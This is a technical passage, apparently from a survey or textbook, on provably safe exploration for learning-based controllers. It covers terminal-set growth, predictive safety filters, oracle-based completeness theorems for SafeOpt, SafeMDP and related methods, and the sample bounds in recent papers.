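The methods so far enlarge the terminal set without using what the controller learns about the dynamics. Learning can also enlarge it, because new data rule out some models and the terminal set has to be invariant only for those that remain. Take the system $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t+g(x_t)$ from the section on changing controllers, with actions of at most 0.3. If $|g(x)|$ can be as large as $0.1|x|$, the controller can hold any state up to 1. If the data reduce this bound to $0.05|x|$, the set extends to 1.2. If $g$ were known to be zero, the set would extend to 1.5, and enlarging it further would require a larger action limit.

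For systems with more state variables, one approach is to draw many dynamics functions from the GP and look for a Lyapunov function that works for all of them. Near the target, each sampled model $i$ is approximately linear, with matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$. The computer searches for a feedback matrix $K$ and a positive definite matrix $P$ such that

$$(A_i+B_iK)^{\top}P\,(A_i+B_iK)\prec P\quad\text{for every } i.$$

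The symbol $\prec$ means that $V(x)=x^{\top}Px$ falls at every state except the target. A level set of $V$ is then invariant under every sampled model if it is small enough that the linear approximations hold and the actions stay within their limits.

Sometimes no such function exists, even if every model is stable. Suppose that after feedback, one possible model moves the state $(x,y)$ to $(2y,0)$ and another moves it to $(0,2x)$. Each brings every state to zero within two steps. But a robust invariant set must also contain every state reached by alternating between them, and alternation takes $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$, then $(0,4)$, then $(8,0)$, growing without bound. The only bounded set invariant under both models is the target itself. The real machine follows one model throughout and is in no danger, but the controller cannot certify a larger set this way until a measurement rules out one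 of the models.

Prajapat and colleagues use similar matrix inequalities to find $K$ and $P$, but their aim is to keep the reachable sets narrow. Their terminal set must be invariant for every model sampled at the start, with a margin for the difference between the true system and the nearest sample. The controller discards models that the data contradict as it runs, but they compute the terminal set only once, before the run. Recomputing it for the remaining models could enlarge it.

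*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* allows the terminal set to grow and suggests constructing it with a common Lyapunov function. Its theorems assume that the set never shrinks, that it stays invariant with a margin under all remaining models, and that the controller can steer between any two of its states within a fixed number of steps. The first condition is easy to meet, because the old set stays invariant as models are ruled out. The last condition becomes harder to meet as the set grows, because the same number of steps must cover a greater distance. The theorems do not show how fast the set will grow, because they take a suitable sequence of sets as given.

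### A filter for any learner

The linear certification scheme is a *predictive safety filter*, which changes only the actions for which it finds no return plan. The actions can come from any learner or from a human driver.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) extends the filter to nonlinear systems. The filter plans with the model's mean prediction and gradually tightens the limits along the plan. For the tightening to work, there must be a feedback policy that can reduce deviations from any planned path at a known rate, but the filter never uses this policy because replanning corrects the deviations instead. A further constraint keeps plans where the model's error bounds are small. As the model improves, this constraint permits more plans, so the certified set can grow even though the terminal set stays the same.

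The theorem states that, for any amount of tightening, the filter is safe with the chosen probability if the model error is small enough. It gives no usable bound on that error, so the experiment used a tightening chosen by random simulation.

In the experiment, a learner had to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging at 0 degrees to upright at 180. The angle had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, leaving almost no room to overshoot. The terminal set consisted of angles within 30 degrees of hanging and speeds up to 30 degrees per second, with the motor off. Plans had 20 steps, and by the last step the tightening had reduced the 30-degree angle bound to about 19 degrees. After eight attempts of 70 steps each, the pendulum reached the upright position without violating a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the learner violated the limits.

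This shows that a system can move far from a small terminal set when plans are long and the model is good. Even near the top, the filter needed a plan that returned to the bottom within 20 steps. Such a plan might not exist for a slower machine, or for one whose tube widens quickly, and a larger terminal set would then help more.

A larger terminal set also leaves more room for mistakes, because if the assumed error bound is too small, every set built from earlier plans inherits the error. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a filter fail. They add a second planning problem that permits but penalizes constraint violations, so it always has a solution. Under their assumptions, its solutions bring the system back to the states where the original filter works. They demonstrate this recovery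 in numerical examples.

Filters of this kind do not encourage the learner to collect data that would enlarge the set, because their only objective is to stay close to the proposed action. If the learner keeps a mass at rest, the filter approves every action, all the certified states lie near the resting position, and the hull stops growing. In the simulations, the system moved outwards because the engineers had chosen informative sine waves or because the task was to swing a pendulum up. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* adds that safety filters usually cannot preserve a learner's own performance guarantees. The integer-line example also showed that correcting actions one at a time can leave a system stuck. For the set to grow reliably, the objective of either the learner or the planner must include the value of new information.

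## Choosing measurements and proving how far the set will grow

A controller that never leaves its initial safe set satisfies every safety theorem in the earlier sections, but it learns almost nothing. We therefore need a separate theorem to show that the certified set will grow, and a standard for how far it should grow. The usual standard is the set that an ideal learner could certify from the same start under the same rules. The truly safe set would be too demanding a standard, because even an ideal learner may be unable to certify parts of it from that start.

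### What an ideal learner could certify

Sui and colleagues used this kind of comparison for SafeOpt in 2015. The ideal learner, or *oracle*, knows the safety value of every state in its current set to within an error $\epsilon$. For states outside the set, it has only the Lipschitz constant $L$. Let $\phi(x)$ be the safety value of state $x$, and let $x$ be safe if $\phi(x)$ is at least $s$. In one step, the oracle expands a set $S$ to

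$$R_\epsilon(S)=S\cup\{x:\ \phi(x')-\epsilon-L\,d(x,x')\ge s\ \text{ for some } x'\in S\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two states. It then applies the same step to the larger set, and continues until nothing changes. The result, $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$, is everything that it can certify from the initial safe set $S_0$.

A made-up example with five states in a row shows where the expansion stops. Neighbouring states are one unit apart, $L$ is 1, the threshold $s$ is 0, and only state 1 is in the initial set. The last two rows give the lowest value the oracle can guarantee for each state based on the state before it.

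| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True safety value | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Guaranteed value, $\epsilon=0.1$ | start | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.05 | not reached |
| Guaranteed value, $\epsilon=0$ | start | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.35 |

All five states are safe, but the oracle with an error of 0.1 stops after state 3, and even the oracle with exact values stops after state 4. Neither certifies state 5 because the constant $L$ is set too high. The true values of neighbouring states differ by at most 0.4, and with $L=0.5$ the oracle would certify all five states despite an error of 0.1.

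An algorithm explores completely, in the sense of these theorems, if its final set $S_n$ satisfies

$$\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)\subseteq S_n\subseteq\bar R_0(S_0).$$

In the example, it has to certify at least states 1 to 3 and at most states 1 to 4. "Complete" exploration can therefore leave out much of the truly safe set if the engineer chose a large $L$.

### The theorem for learned dynamics

For their 2017 algorithm, Berkenkamp and colleagues needed a more complicated oracle, because a state's safety there depends on the policy. This oracle knows $v$ at the next state to within $\epsilon$ for every state-action pair in its current set. In each round, it first uses the Lipschitz constants to find all the pairs that provably lower $v$. It then picks the policy that uses only those pairs and has the largest level set. Finally, it adds each pair in the level set that provably leads back into it.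 If $c$ is the new level, the oracle can add a pair $z'$ when some pair $z$ that it already knows satisfies

$$v(f(z))+\epsilon+L_vL_f\,\|z-z'\|\le c,$$

where $f=h+g$ is the true dynamics.

The real algorithm has to reduce its uncertainty by measuring. It always measures at the pair in its safe set $S_n$ with the widest interval for $v$ at the next state. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $S_n$ never exceeds $\bar R_0(S_0)$ and contains $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ after at most $n^*$ measurements. Here $n^*$ is the smallest number for which

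$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}}\ \ge\ \frac{C\,q\,L_v^2\,\bigl(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\bigr)}{\epsilon^2},\qquad C=\frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

The vertical bars denote the number of state-action pairs on the grid, $q$ is the number of state components, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the confidence scaling and information capacity from the section on error bounds.

The theorem as given here differs from the printed version in two details. The printed version has $L_v^2$ in the denominator, but the paper's derivation puts it in the numerator, which makes sense because a steep $v$ turns the same model error into a wider interval. In the printed version, $S_n$ also contains the oracle's set for all $n>0$, but the proof shows this only once the algorithm has taken enough measurements.

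A finite $n^*$ also requires a condition on the kernel that the paper doesn't mention. The left-hand side is certain to become large enough only if $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, because $\beta_n^2$ grows in proportion to $\gamma_n$. For the usual kernels, $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, which is not enough. Smooth kernels meet the stricter condition, but rough ones in many dimensions may not.

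### The proof

The first step is to show that uncertainty must fall as long as the safe set stays the same. Each measurement at an uncertain point provides information, and the total information is limited. Suppose that the noise is 0.1 and the capacity is 20 nats. A measurement where the standard deviation is at least 0.1 provides at least 0.35 nats, so the algorithm can take at most 57 such measurements. Since it always measures at the most uncertain point, the standard deviation must then be below 0.1 throughout the set. In general, if the set has not changed since measurement $n_0$, the widest interval satisfies

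$$u_n-l_n\le L_v\sqrt{\frac{C\,q\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n}{n-n_0}},$$

where $u_n$ and $l_n$ are the upper and lower bounds on $v$ at the next state.

Once every interval is narrower than $\epsilon$, the algorithm knows at least as much about this set as the oracle does. It can therefore add every pair that the oracle could add in one round. If the oracle could add nothing, then $R_\epsilon(S_n)=S_n$, and further rounds would not change the set either. A larger starting set never leads the oracle to a smaller result, and $S_n$ contains $S_0$, so

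$$\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)\subseteq\bar R_\epsilon(S_n)=S_n,$$

which means that exploration is complete.

Otherwise the set grows, and the argument repeats with the larger set. This can happen only finitely many times, because every round adds at least one pair from a finite grid. The set also cannot grow beyond $\bar R_0(S_0)$. The algorithm's upper bounds on $v$ are never below the true values, so the algorithm never certifies a pair that the exact oracle would reject.

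The proof shows that exploration finishes, but its bound on the number of measurements is far too high to use for planning an experiment. For $q=2$, $L_v=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$, a noise level of 0.1 and 1,000 pairs, with the earlier illustrative values of 3.0 for $\beta$ and 20 for $\gamma$, the bound is more than 60 million measurements, while the pendulum experiment used 50. The proof assumes that each round adds only one new pair, and it counts the measurements needed to reduce the uncertainty afresh in every round. In practice, one measurement often certifies many pairs. The bound also rises as the grid gets finer, even though the machine is the same. With two state variables and one action, halving the spacing in every direction creates eight times as many pairs and raises the bound about eightfold.

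The theorem also assumes that the controller can bring the machine to any state it selects in the certified region. If it cannot reach some of these states, it may be unable to take the required measurements, and the set could stop growing early.

### A safe state is useless without a way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* builds reachability into the oracle. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, works on a finite set of states. It knows exactly where each action leads, but has to learn which states are safe. (The dynamics methods do the opposite, since they know the limits and learn how the system moves.)

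A new state must pass three tests. The first is the Lipschitz test from SafeOpt, here written $R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon$. The second is that one action must lead to it from the current set:

$$R^{\text{reach}}(S)=S\cup\{x:\ x=f(x',a)\ \text{for some } x'\in S \text{ and action } a\}.$$

The last test is for a way back. The states that can return in one step to a set $S$ while staying in a larger set $I$ are

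$$R^{\text{ret}}(I,S)=S\cup\{x\in I:\ f(x,a)\in S\ \text{for some action } a\}.$$

Applying this operator repeatedly gives $\bar R^{\text{ret}}(I,S)$, which allows return routes of any length. The oracle's step is the intersection

$$R_\epsilon(S)=R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S)\cap R^{\text{reach}}(S)\cap\bar R^{\text{ret}}\bigl(R^{\text{safe}}_\epsilon(S),S\bigr).$$

In the five-state example, suppose a rover can drop off a ledge from state 2 to state 3 but cannot climb back. State 3 passes the first two tests and fails the third, so the expansion stops at state 2. A track from state 3 back to state 1 would help only if the rover could already certify every state along it.

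SafeMDP is also more selective about where it measures, considering only *expanders*, the certified states at which the best plausible measurement would certify a new state. It travels to the most uncertain expander along the shortest safe path. It stops when no expanders remain or all their intervals are narrower than $\epsilon$.

The paper proves complete exploration relative to this stricter oracle, and its bound on measurements has almost the same form as the one above. The theorem does not bound the distance travelled, which could be much larger because the most uncertain expander may be on the far side of the explored area. The proof also doesn't show any benefit from skipping uninformative states, so the evidence for using expanders comes from the experiment.

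The experiment used a map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version that measured at the most uncertain safe location, whether or not this could expand the set, was also safe but covered only a small part of the area. Without the return test, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A method that checked reachability but not slopes crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action, as did random exploration.

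This is good evidence that both the return test and the expanders matter, although it comes from one map. The guarantee does not apply to this run, because the experiment fixed the confidence scaling at 2 and used kernel constants tuned for both safety and good exploration.

### When actions have random results

A rover on sand may skid, so that the same action leads to different places on different attempts. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend the tests to random transitions with known probabilities. Their one-step return operator is

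$$r(S,I)=S\cup\{x\in I:\ \text{some action has } P(x_{\text{next}}\in S)>0 \text{ and } P(x_{\text{next}}\in I)=1\}.$$

The action must have some chance of returning to $S$ and no chance of leaving $I$, the set of states that pass the Lipschitz test.

The algorithm may need several rounds of repeated application. Suppose that the only action from state A leads home half the time and to state B the other half, and that B is safe but has no exit. In the first round, A passes because B is in $I$, but B fails because it has no chance of getting home. The algorithm then replaces $I$ with the states that passed and repeats the calculation. A now fails because its action could lead to B, which is no longer in $I$. The algorithm stops when a round removes no states.

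If B had an action leading back to A, both states would pass. The rover might move back and forth between them several times before getting home, but the chance that 20 attempts from A all fail is about one in a million. It is certain to return eventually, but not within any fixed number of steps. It also has to replan after each step, because the right action depends on where it has ended up.

The algorithm applies a similar test to reaching a state. It adds a target state only if it finds an action that might lead there and every other possible result of that action also has a safe way back.

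The algorithm explores to reach a goal rather than to map everything. It keeps a pessimistic set of states that are safe even at the worst value within the error bounds, and an optimistic set of states that are safe at the best value. The robot moves only within the pessimistic set. The algorithm finds the states in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one that are most promising by some criterion, such as distance to the goal, and takes measurements at uncertain states near them. This avoids measuring areas that don't matter for the task, but no theorem guarantees that exploration will be complete.

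Shinde and colleagues compared the method with a 2019 successor to SafeMDP that ignores randomness. They modified this successor to check its next intended state and replan if necessary. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Experiment | Runs | Reached goal, older method | Violations, older method | Reached goal, new method | Violations, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | 80 | 35 | 65 | 100 | 0 |
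| Continuous positions | 425 | 41.8 | 49.8 | 70.4 | 6.8 |
| Continuous positions, shrinking $\beta$ | 425 | 48.2 | 51.3 | 88.5 | 9.9 |
| Arm pushing objects, shrinking $\beta$ | 55 | 36.4 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 0 |

On the grid, the robot moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped to one of two diagonal neighbours. There were no violations in 80 runs, which is a strong result compared with the older method's 65% violation rate but is still consistent with a true rate of 3 or 4%.

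The continuous version drops the return test, so the robot can get stuck. In about 23% of the runs with fixed $\beta$, it neither reached the goal nor violated a limit. Letting $\beta$ shrink to as little as 1.45 when the robot had nowhere left to explore helped more runs reach the goal but also led to more violations. Shinde and colleagues blame the violations mainly on poorly chosen GP constants.

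In the object experiment, a simulated arm had to cross a table without tipping any of several identical-looking containers too far. Its row in the results table is for the more cautious of two noise settings. With the other setting, the arm reached the goal in 81.8% of runs and exceeded the tipping limit in 3.6%. A real arm also pushed past weighted crisp cans in two layouts without tipping any too far, while a controller that went straight for the goal knocked cans over.

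### Why unbounded noise rules out permanent safety

The return operator requires the next state to be in $I$ with probability 1. No bounded set can meet this requirement under normally distributed noise, because there is always some chance of a disturbance large enough to push the state outside the set. Shinde and colleagues dropped the return test from the continuous version because sets are hard to track there, but no bounded set could have passed it under their noise model.

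If the system leaves the safe set with probability at least $p > 0$ at each step, whatever the controller does, the probability of staying inside for $T$ steps is at most $(1-p)^T$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows. For example, if $p$ is one in a million and the system takes 100 steps per second, it has at most a 34% chance of staying inside for three hours. In the theorem for deterministic dynamics, $\delta$ accounts only for the possibility that the error bounds are wrong, and if they are right, the system stays safe forever. No amount of data can provide the same guarantee for a system with unbounded disturbances.

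A proof must therefore bound the noise, limit the running time or accept some rate of failure. Shinde and colleagues truncated the noise in their continuous simulations at three standard deviations in each direction. The version with fixed $\beta$ ran for 267 steps on average. Without truncation, about three quarters of runs of that length would have included at least one larger disturbance, so the violation rates in the table might be higher with ordinary Gaussian noise.

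### Expanding a set of controllers

If an engineer can reset the machine after every trial, the controller no longer has to steer it to the state where each measurement is taken. Each trial can test a complete policy, and the safe set can consist of policies instead of states. The expansion is then closer to SafeOpt's, where the learner can try any certified setting next.

Optimism can guide the choice of policy, as it guides the choice of measurements in the grid experiments. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) learns a probabilistic model of the dynamics and plans optimistically about what is still unknown, while remaining pessimistic about the safety constraints. Suppose a policy's reward could be anywhere from 5 to 9 and its safety cost from 0.2 to 0.8, with a limit of 1. The planner would value the policy at 9 and allow it, because even its highest possible cost is within the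 limit. Another policy with a possible reward of 12 but a possible cost of 1.3 would be ruled out until better data narrowed its cost range to within the limit. Even if the first policy earns a low reward, trying it improves the model.

Under regularity assumptions, As and colleagues prove that their method stays safe during learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. This goal differs from complete exploration because the learner need not explore safe regions that would not improve its policy. They also report that a practical variant, which can learn from images, achieves state-of-the-art results on difficult exploration tasks in standard benchmarks.

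The definition of "safe" matters as much as how far the set grows. Reinforcement learning often limits the *expected* cost of a trial. If a crash has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.1 allows one trial in ten to end in a crash. A per-trajectory guarantee is stricter because it limits the probability that anything goes wrong at any time during a run.

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, use a definition that is easy to mistake for a guarantee per trajectory. They study systems with continuous random disturbances and controllers described by a few parameters $\theta$. The safety level of a controller up to time $T$ is

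$$\inf_{t\le T}P\bigl(\text{the state at time } t \text{ is safe}\bigr),$$

and it must be at least $1-\varepsilon$. This is the probability of being safe at the worst single moment. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a tenth of the runs could leave the safe region during the first tenth of the trial and return, another tenth during the second, and so on. At every moment 90% of the runs would be safe, yet every run would have left the region at some point.

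The method starts with at least one controller known to be safe. It runs each selected controller many times from the same distribution of starting states, then estimates the probability that the system is safe at a chosen time and the probability that it is in a state from which it can be reset. A kernel model extends these estimates to similar controllers and other times. The next trial uses the most uncertain combination of controller and time among those whose lower bounds on both probabilities are high enough. Learning stops when the remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen value $\eta$.

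The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that every selected controller meets both thresholds and that the estimates in the final set have errors proportional to $\eta$. For sufficiently smooth systems, the method stops after selecting at most on the order of $\eta^{-3}$ controllers, provided that the number of runs per controller is at least on the order of the cube of the number of controllers. Under this rule, halving $\eta$ requires eight times as many controllers and 512 times as many runs of each, or about 4,000 times as many runs in total. Brogat-Motte and colleagues do not analyse the size of the final set. The theorem would hold even if the set barely grew, so it has no equivalent of the oracle comparison.

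Their simulation suggests that growth can be slow. An object had to stay inside a square, part of which had strong random disturbances, and finish near its starting point. The controller chose two directions of travel and then steered back. The method selected 1,000 controllers at each of several thresholds. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted safety probability for controllers across the whole parameter range.

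| Permitted failure probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.701 |
| 0.3 | 0.522 |
| 0.5 | 0.374 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

Over the whole range, all three models learned under a safety limit did worse than guessing a probability of 0.5 for every controller, which would give an error of at most 0.25. This is probably because the kernel model predicts values near zero far from its data, and the safety limits kept the data within a small part of the range. Such errors are cautious, since the model classifies safe controllers as unsafe. The simulation also clipped the controls to help keep the object inside the square, so the learned bounds were not its only protection.

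The method requires repeatedly returning the system to its starting conditions. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that this is usually possible for drones and driving robots during training. In a batch chemical reactor, however, a reset is often possible only early on, before irreversible reactions occur.

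## Learning in one run without resets

A drone in flight or a car on the road has to learn from one continuous run, because nobody can put it back at a chosen starting state between experiments. To measure its unknown dynamics at a particular state, the controller must first steer the machine there, which requires the knowledge that the measurement is meant to provide. A drone that aims for a height of 3 m may end up at 2.6 m because of a downdraught it has never measured. The 2017 exploration theorem avoids this circularity by assuming that the controller can reach any state it selects in the certified region.

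### Known dynamics, unknown hazards

Learning without resets is easier if the machine's dynamics are known exactly and only the locations of hazards must be learned. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) solves this version of the problem. An unknown function $q(x)$ is negative wherever there is a hazard, and the machine can measure $q$ only at its own state, with noise. A GP gives a lower bound $l_n$ and an upper bound $u_n$ on $q$, and the states with $l_n\ge0$ form the pessimistic set.

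The controller may measure at any state in the pessimistic set where $u_n-l_n\ge\epsilon$, provided that it can get there and return to a known safe set without leaving the pessimistic set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it never enters a hazard, and it runs out of such states after at most $n^*$ measurements, where $n^*$ is the largest number for which

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}}\le\frac{8}{\epsilon^2\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

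With the illustrative values from the previous section, this is about 31,000 measurements, compared with more than 60 million from the 2017 theorem. The two theorems concern different problems, but nearly all of the difference comes from the factor of 1,000 grid points in the older bound. The new proof avoids that factor by counting measurements. Each measurement adds at least $\epsilon^2$ to a sum of squared interval widths, and the information capacity limits that sum whether or not the safe set grows.

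The rule also suits a moving machine better, because the controller can pick a nearby state that is uncertain enough instead of travelling to the most uncertain one.

SageMPC, the algorithm built on this theorem, adds three shortcuts. It uses a known Lipschitz constant to certify states further from its measurements, explores only as far as a goal requires, and replans as soon as it has new information. Prajapat and colleagues show that the guarantees still hold with these changes, and they demonstrate the algorithm on a simulated car among complicated obstacles. But the method depends on steering the system exactly, so it cannot be used to learn the dynamics themselves.

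### Safe policies instead of safe states

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler, Zeilinger and Krause remove the need for exact steering. The controller is now given the limits on states and actions but not the dynamics. They ask which policies the controller can safely carry out, rather than which states it can reach.

A policy here is a plan of $H$ feedback rules, one for each step, that starts in the current safe set $X_n$. It is safe under a given dynamics function if it respects all the limits for every possible noise sequence and ends in $X_n$. With $M_n$ again denoting the dynamics functions that the data have not ruled out, there are three sets of policies:

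$$\begin{aligned}\Pi_n^{p}&=\{\pi:\ \text{safe under every } f\in M_n\},\\ \Pi_n^{*,\epsilon}&=\{\pi:\ \text{safe with margin } \epsilon \text{ under the true dynamics}\},\\ \Pi_n^{o,\epsilon}&=\{\pi:\ \text{safe with margin } \epsilon \text{ under at least one } f\in M_n\}.\end{aligned}$$

If the margin is zero and the error bounds hold, the true set contains the pessimistic set, and the optimistic set contains the true set.

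A made-up cart shows how these sets change. Its motor moves it by $b$ times the commanded distance. The true value of $b$ is 1, but the data so far show only that it is between 0.8 and 1.2. Each policy sends the cart out by a commanded distance $a$ and back by the same amount, and the cart must stay within 3 m of its starting point. A policy is safe for every possible $b$ if $a\le2.5$ (the pessimistic limit), truly safe if $a\le3$, and safe for at least one possible $b$ if $a\le3.75$. With a margin of 0.1 m, the last two limits become 2.9 and 3.625. Once measurements have narrowed $b$ to between 0.97 and 1.03, the pessimistic limit rises to 2.91, so the pessimistic set includes every policy that is truly safe with that margin.

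This is the paper's definition of complete exploration. Once exploration is complete, the controller can safely use every policy that is truly safe with margin $\epsilon$, though it may first need a few steps to bring the machine to the right starting state within $X_n$.

Like the earlier definitions for states, this one excludes anything beyond an unsafe gap. If the known routes all pass to the left of a pillar, continuously deforming one into a route on the right would take it through the pillar, so the theorem does not guarantee that the controller will ever certify a route on the right.

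### A missed target is still informative

In each round, the controller looks for a pessimistic policy that, under at least one dynamics function in $M_n$, would reach a state where the uncertainty $w_n=2\beta_n\sigma_n$ is at least $\epsilon_d$. This uncertainty is the width of the error interval for the next state. The controller carries out the policy, records every step and updates the model.

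Suppose a drone has never flown above 2 m. Its plan reaches 3 m if there is a strong updraught, which the data do not exclude. The plan is safe with or without the updraught, because it is in the pessimistic set. The drone also learns something in either case. If it reaches 3 m, it measures the air there. If it reaches only 2 m, the updraught was weaker than the plan assumed, and the drone has flown through places where the model was uncertain enough to allow that difference.

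A small miss could be due to noise alone, so the proof has to establish how uncertain the target must be. Let $L$ limit how much one step can magnify the distance between two trajectories, let $L_w$ be the Lipschitz constant of the uncertainty, and let $\bar\eta$ be the largest possible noise. Suppose that the whole run provided no useful measurement, so that the uncertainty was below $\epsilon_c$ at every state the machine visited. If the planned and actual states are a distance $d_h$ apart after $h$ steps, the uncertainty at the planned state is below $\epsilon_c+L_wd_h$. One step later, the distance is at most

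$$d_{h+1}\le(L+L_w)\,d_h+\epsilon_c+\bar\eta.$$

Starting from zero, it can never exceed $S(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta)$, where

$$S=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k.$$

The uncertainty at every planned state must then be below

$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_w\,S\,(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta).$$

But the controller chose the plan because the uncertainty was at least $\epsilon_d$ somewhere along it. This is a contradiction, so the machine must have visited at least one state where the uncertainty was $\epsilon_c$ or more. The proof doesn't identify that state, so the useful measurement may come from a state along the way rather than from the intended target.

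The threshold grows quickly with the length of the plan. With $L=1.1$, $L_w=0.1$ and both $\epsilon_c$ and $\bar\eta$ equal to 0.01, it is about 0.062 for 10 steps and about 2.4 for 30. In the second case, the controller may stop exploring while its predictions of the next state still have intervals more than two units wide. (The paper's main text prints the sum with powers of $L$ alone, which would give 0.34 for 30 steps. The proof needs the larger value.)

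### What the theorem guarantees

The controller stops when no pessimistic policy from its current state reaches an uncertainty of $\epsilon_d$ under any remaining dynamics function. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the machine stays within its limits at all times, exploration is complete when the controller stops, and this happens after at most $n^*$ plans. Here $n^*$ is the largest number for which

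$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}}\le\frac{C_1}{\epsilon_c^2},\qquad C_1=\frac{8H}{\ln(1+H\sigma^{-2})}.$$

As before, $n^*$ is finite only if $\beta_n^2\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. For a Matérn kernel, known results on $\gamma_n$ ensure this if the smoothness $\nu$ is greater than half the number of inputs. A car with four state variables and two actions would need $\nu>3$, which excludes the common choice of 2.5. Even when $n^*$ is finite, it is mainly of theoretical interest because it can be very large. With 10-step plans, $\epsilon_c=\sigma=0.01$, a confidence scaling of 8 and a capacity of only 20 nats, $n^*$ is about 89 million plans.

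Safety follows from the use of pessimistic policies. To show that exploration is complete, suppose that some optimistic policy were still outside the pessimistic set when the controller stopped. Because the policies are connected, one such policy would be almost identical to a pessimistic policy. The uncertainty along its path would be small, so its trajectories under all the remaining dynamics functions would stay within $\epsilon/2$ of one another. One of these trajectories respects the limits with a margin of $\epsilon/2$, so all of them respect the limits. The policy would therefore be in the pessimistic set, which contradicts the assumption.

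This argument requires $\epsilon$ to be much larger than $\epsilon_d$, because small errors build up along a plan. If actions change no faster than the state, $\epsilon$ must be somewhat more than $4S\epsilon_d$. The table gives both values for the example above and for a system in which feedback reduces $L$ to 0.7.

| Steps in the plan | $\epsilon_d$, $L=1.1$ | $\epsilon$, $L=1.1$ | $\epsilon_d$, $L=0.7$ | $\epsilon$, $L=0.7$ |
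|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.062 | 6.8 | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 11,000 | 0.020 | 0.47 |

If trajectories can spread apart, few machines can use the guarantee even for 10-step plans, because they would have to stay 6.8 units away from every limit. The margin stays below half a unit for plans of any length if feedback pulls the trajectories together. According to the paper, the bounds grow exponentially with the horizon when $L$ exceeds 1, but the condition $L<1$ can refer to a weighted distance, so an engineer may be able to meet it by rescaling the state variables.

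The theorem also relies on the three conditions on the safe set described earlier. Because the set never shrinks, a plan that ends in it remains valid after later updates. Invariance ensures that at least one safe plan always exists, and controllability lets the next experiment start from wherever the last one ended. The invariance condition includes the margin $\epsilon$, so with a margin of 6.8, the safe set would have to be more than 13 units wide before exploration began.

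### How many samples any method needs

Prajapat, Köhler, Zeilinger and Krause also prove how many samples every algorithm needs in the worst case to find a nearly optimal policy. They consider a special case in which the next state depends only on the action, and the reward is the state itself. Finding the best policy then means finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements, for which lower bounds already exist. If the function has $d$ inputs and a norm of at most $B$, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

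$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right)^{d/2}\ \text{(squared exponential)},\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right)^{d/\nu}\ \text{(Matérn)}.$$

(The theorem prints the number of state variables in place of $d$, but the function in its proof takes the action as its input.)

For a Matérn function with four inputs and $\nu=2.5$, halving the permitted loss multiplies this minimum by about 12. No exploration strategy can avoid this increase for every such function, although a particular machine may be easier to learn.

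For the squared exponential kernel, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* gives an upper bound for its algorithm with the same factor of $1/\epsilon^2$ and the logarithm raised to the power $2d$ instead of $d/2$. It describes the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but these factors can be large. With $B=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and four inputs, the logarithm raised to the power $d/2$ is about 21, and raised to the power $2d$ it is about 200,000. The gap is larger for the Matérn kernel.

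### Exploring only as far as the task requires

Learning everything that is safe to learn wastes time if the machine has a job to do. SageDynX, the practical algorithm in the same paper, solves two planning problems to determine whether more exploration could still increase the reward. The optimistic problem finds the highest reward any policy in the optimistic set could achieve under any remaining dynamics function. The pessimistic problem finds the highest reward the controller can already guarantee, using the mean model's prediction minus an allowance for uncertainty. If the guaranteed reward is close enough to the optimistic one, the controller returns to the safe set, stops exploring and uses the pessimistic policy from then on.

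Suppose a racing car can guarantee a reward of 95 on asphalt and could earn at most 80 on grass, however well it grips there. The car then never needs to learn how it handles on grass. If the best case on asphalt is 97 and the permitted gap between the guaranteed reward and the best case is 3, the car can stop exploring, even though some corners remain uncertain.

Until then, SageDynX repeats the following steps.

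1. Plan a pessimistic policy from the current state. It must pass through a state with an uncertainty of at least $\epsilon_d$ and should also serve the task, for example by staying close to the optimistic plan.
2. Follow the policy until it has provided a measurement where the uncertainty was at least $\epsilon_c$.
3. Update the model and plan again from there, without first returning to the safe set.

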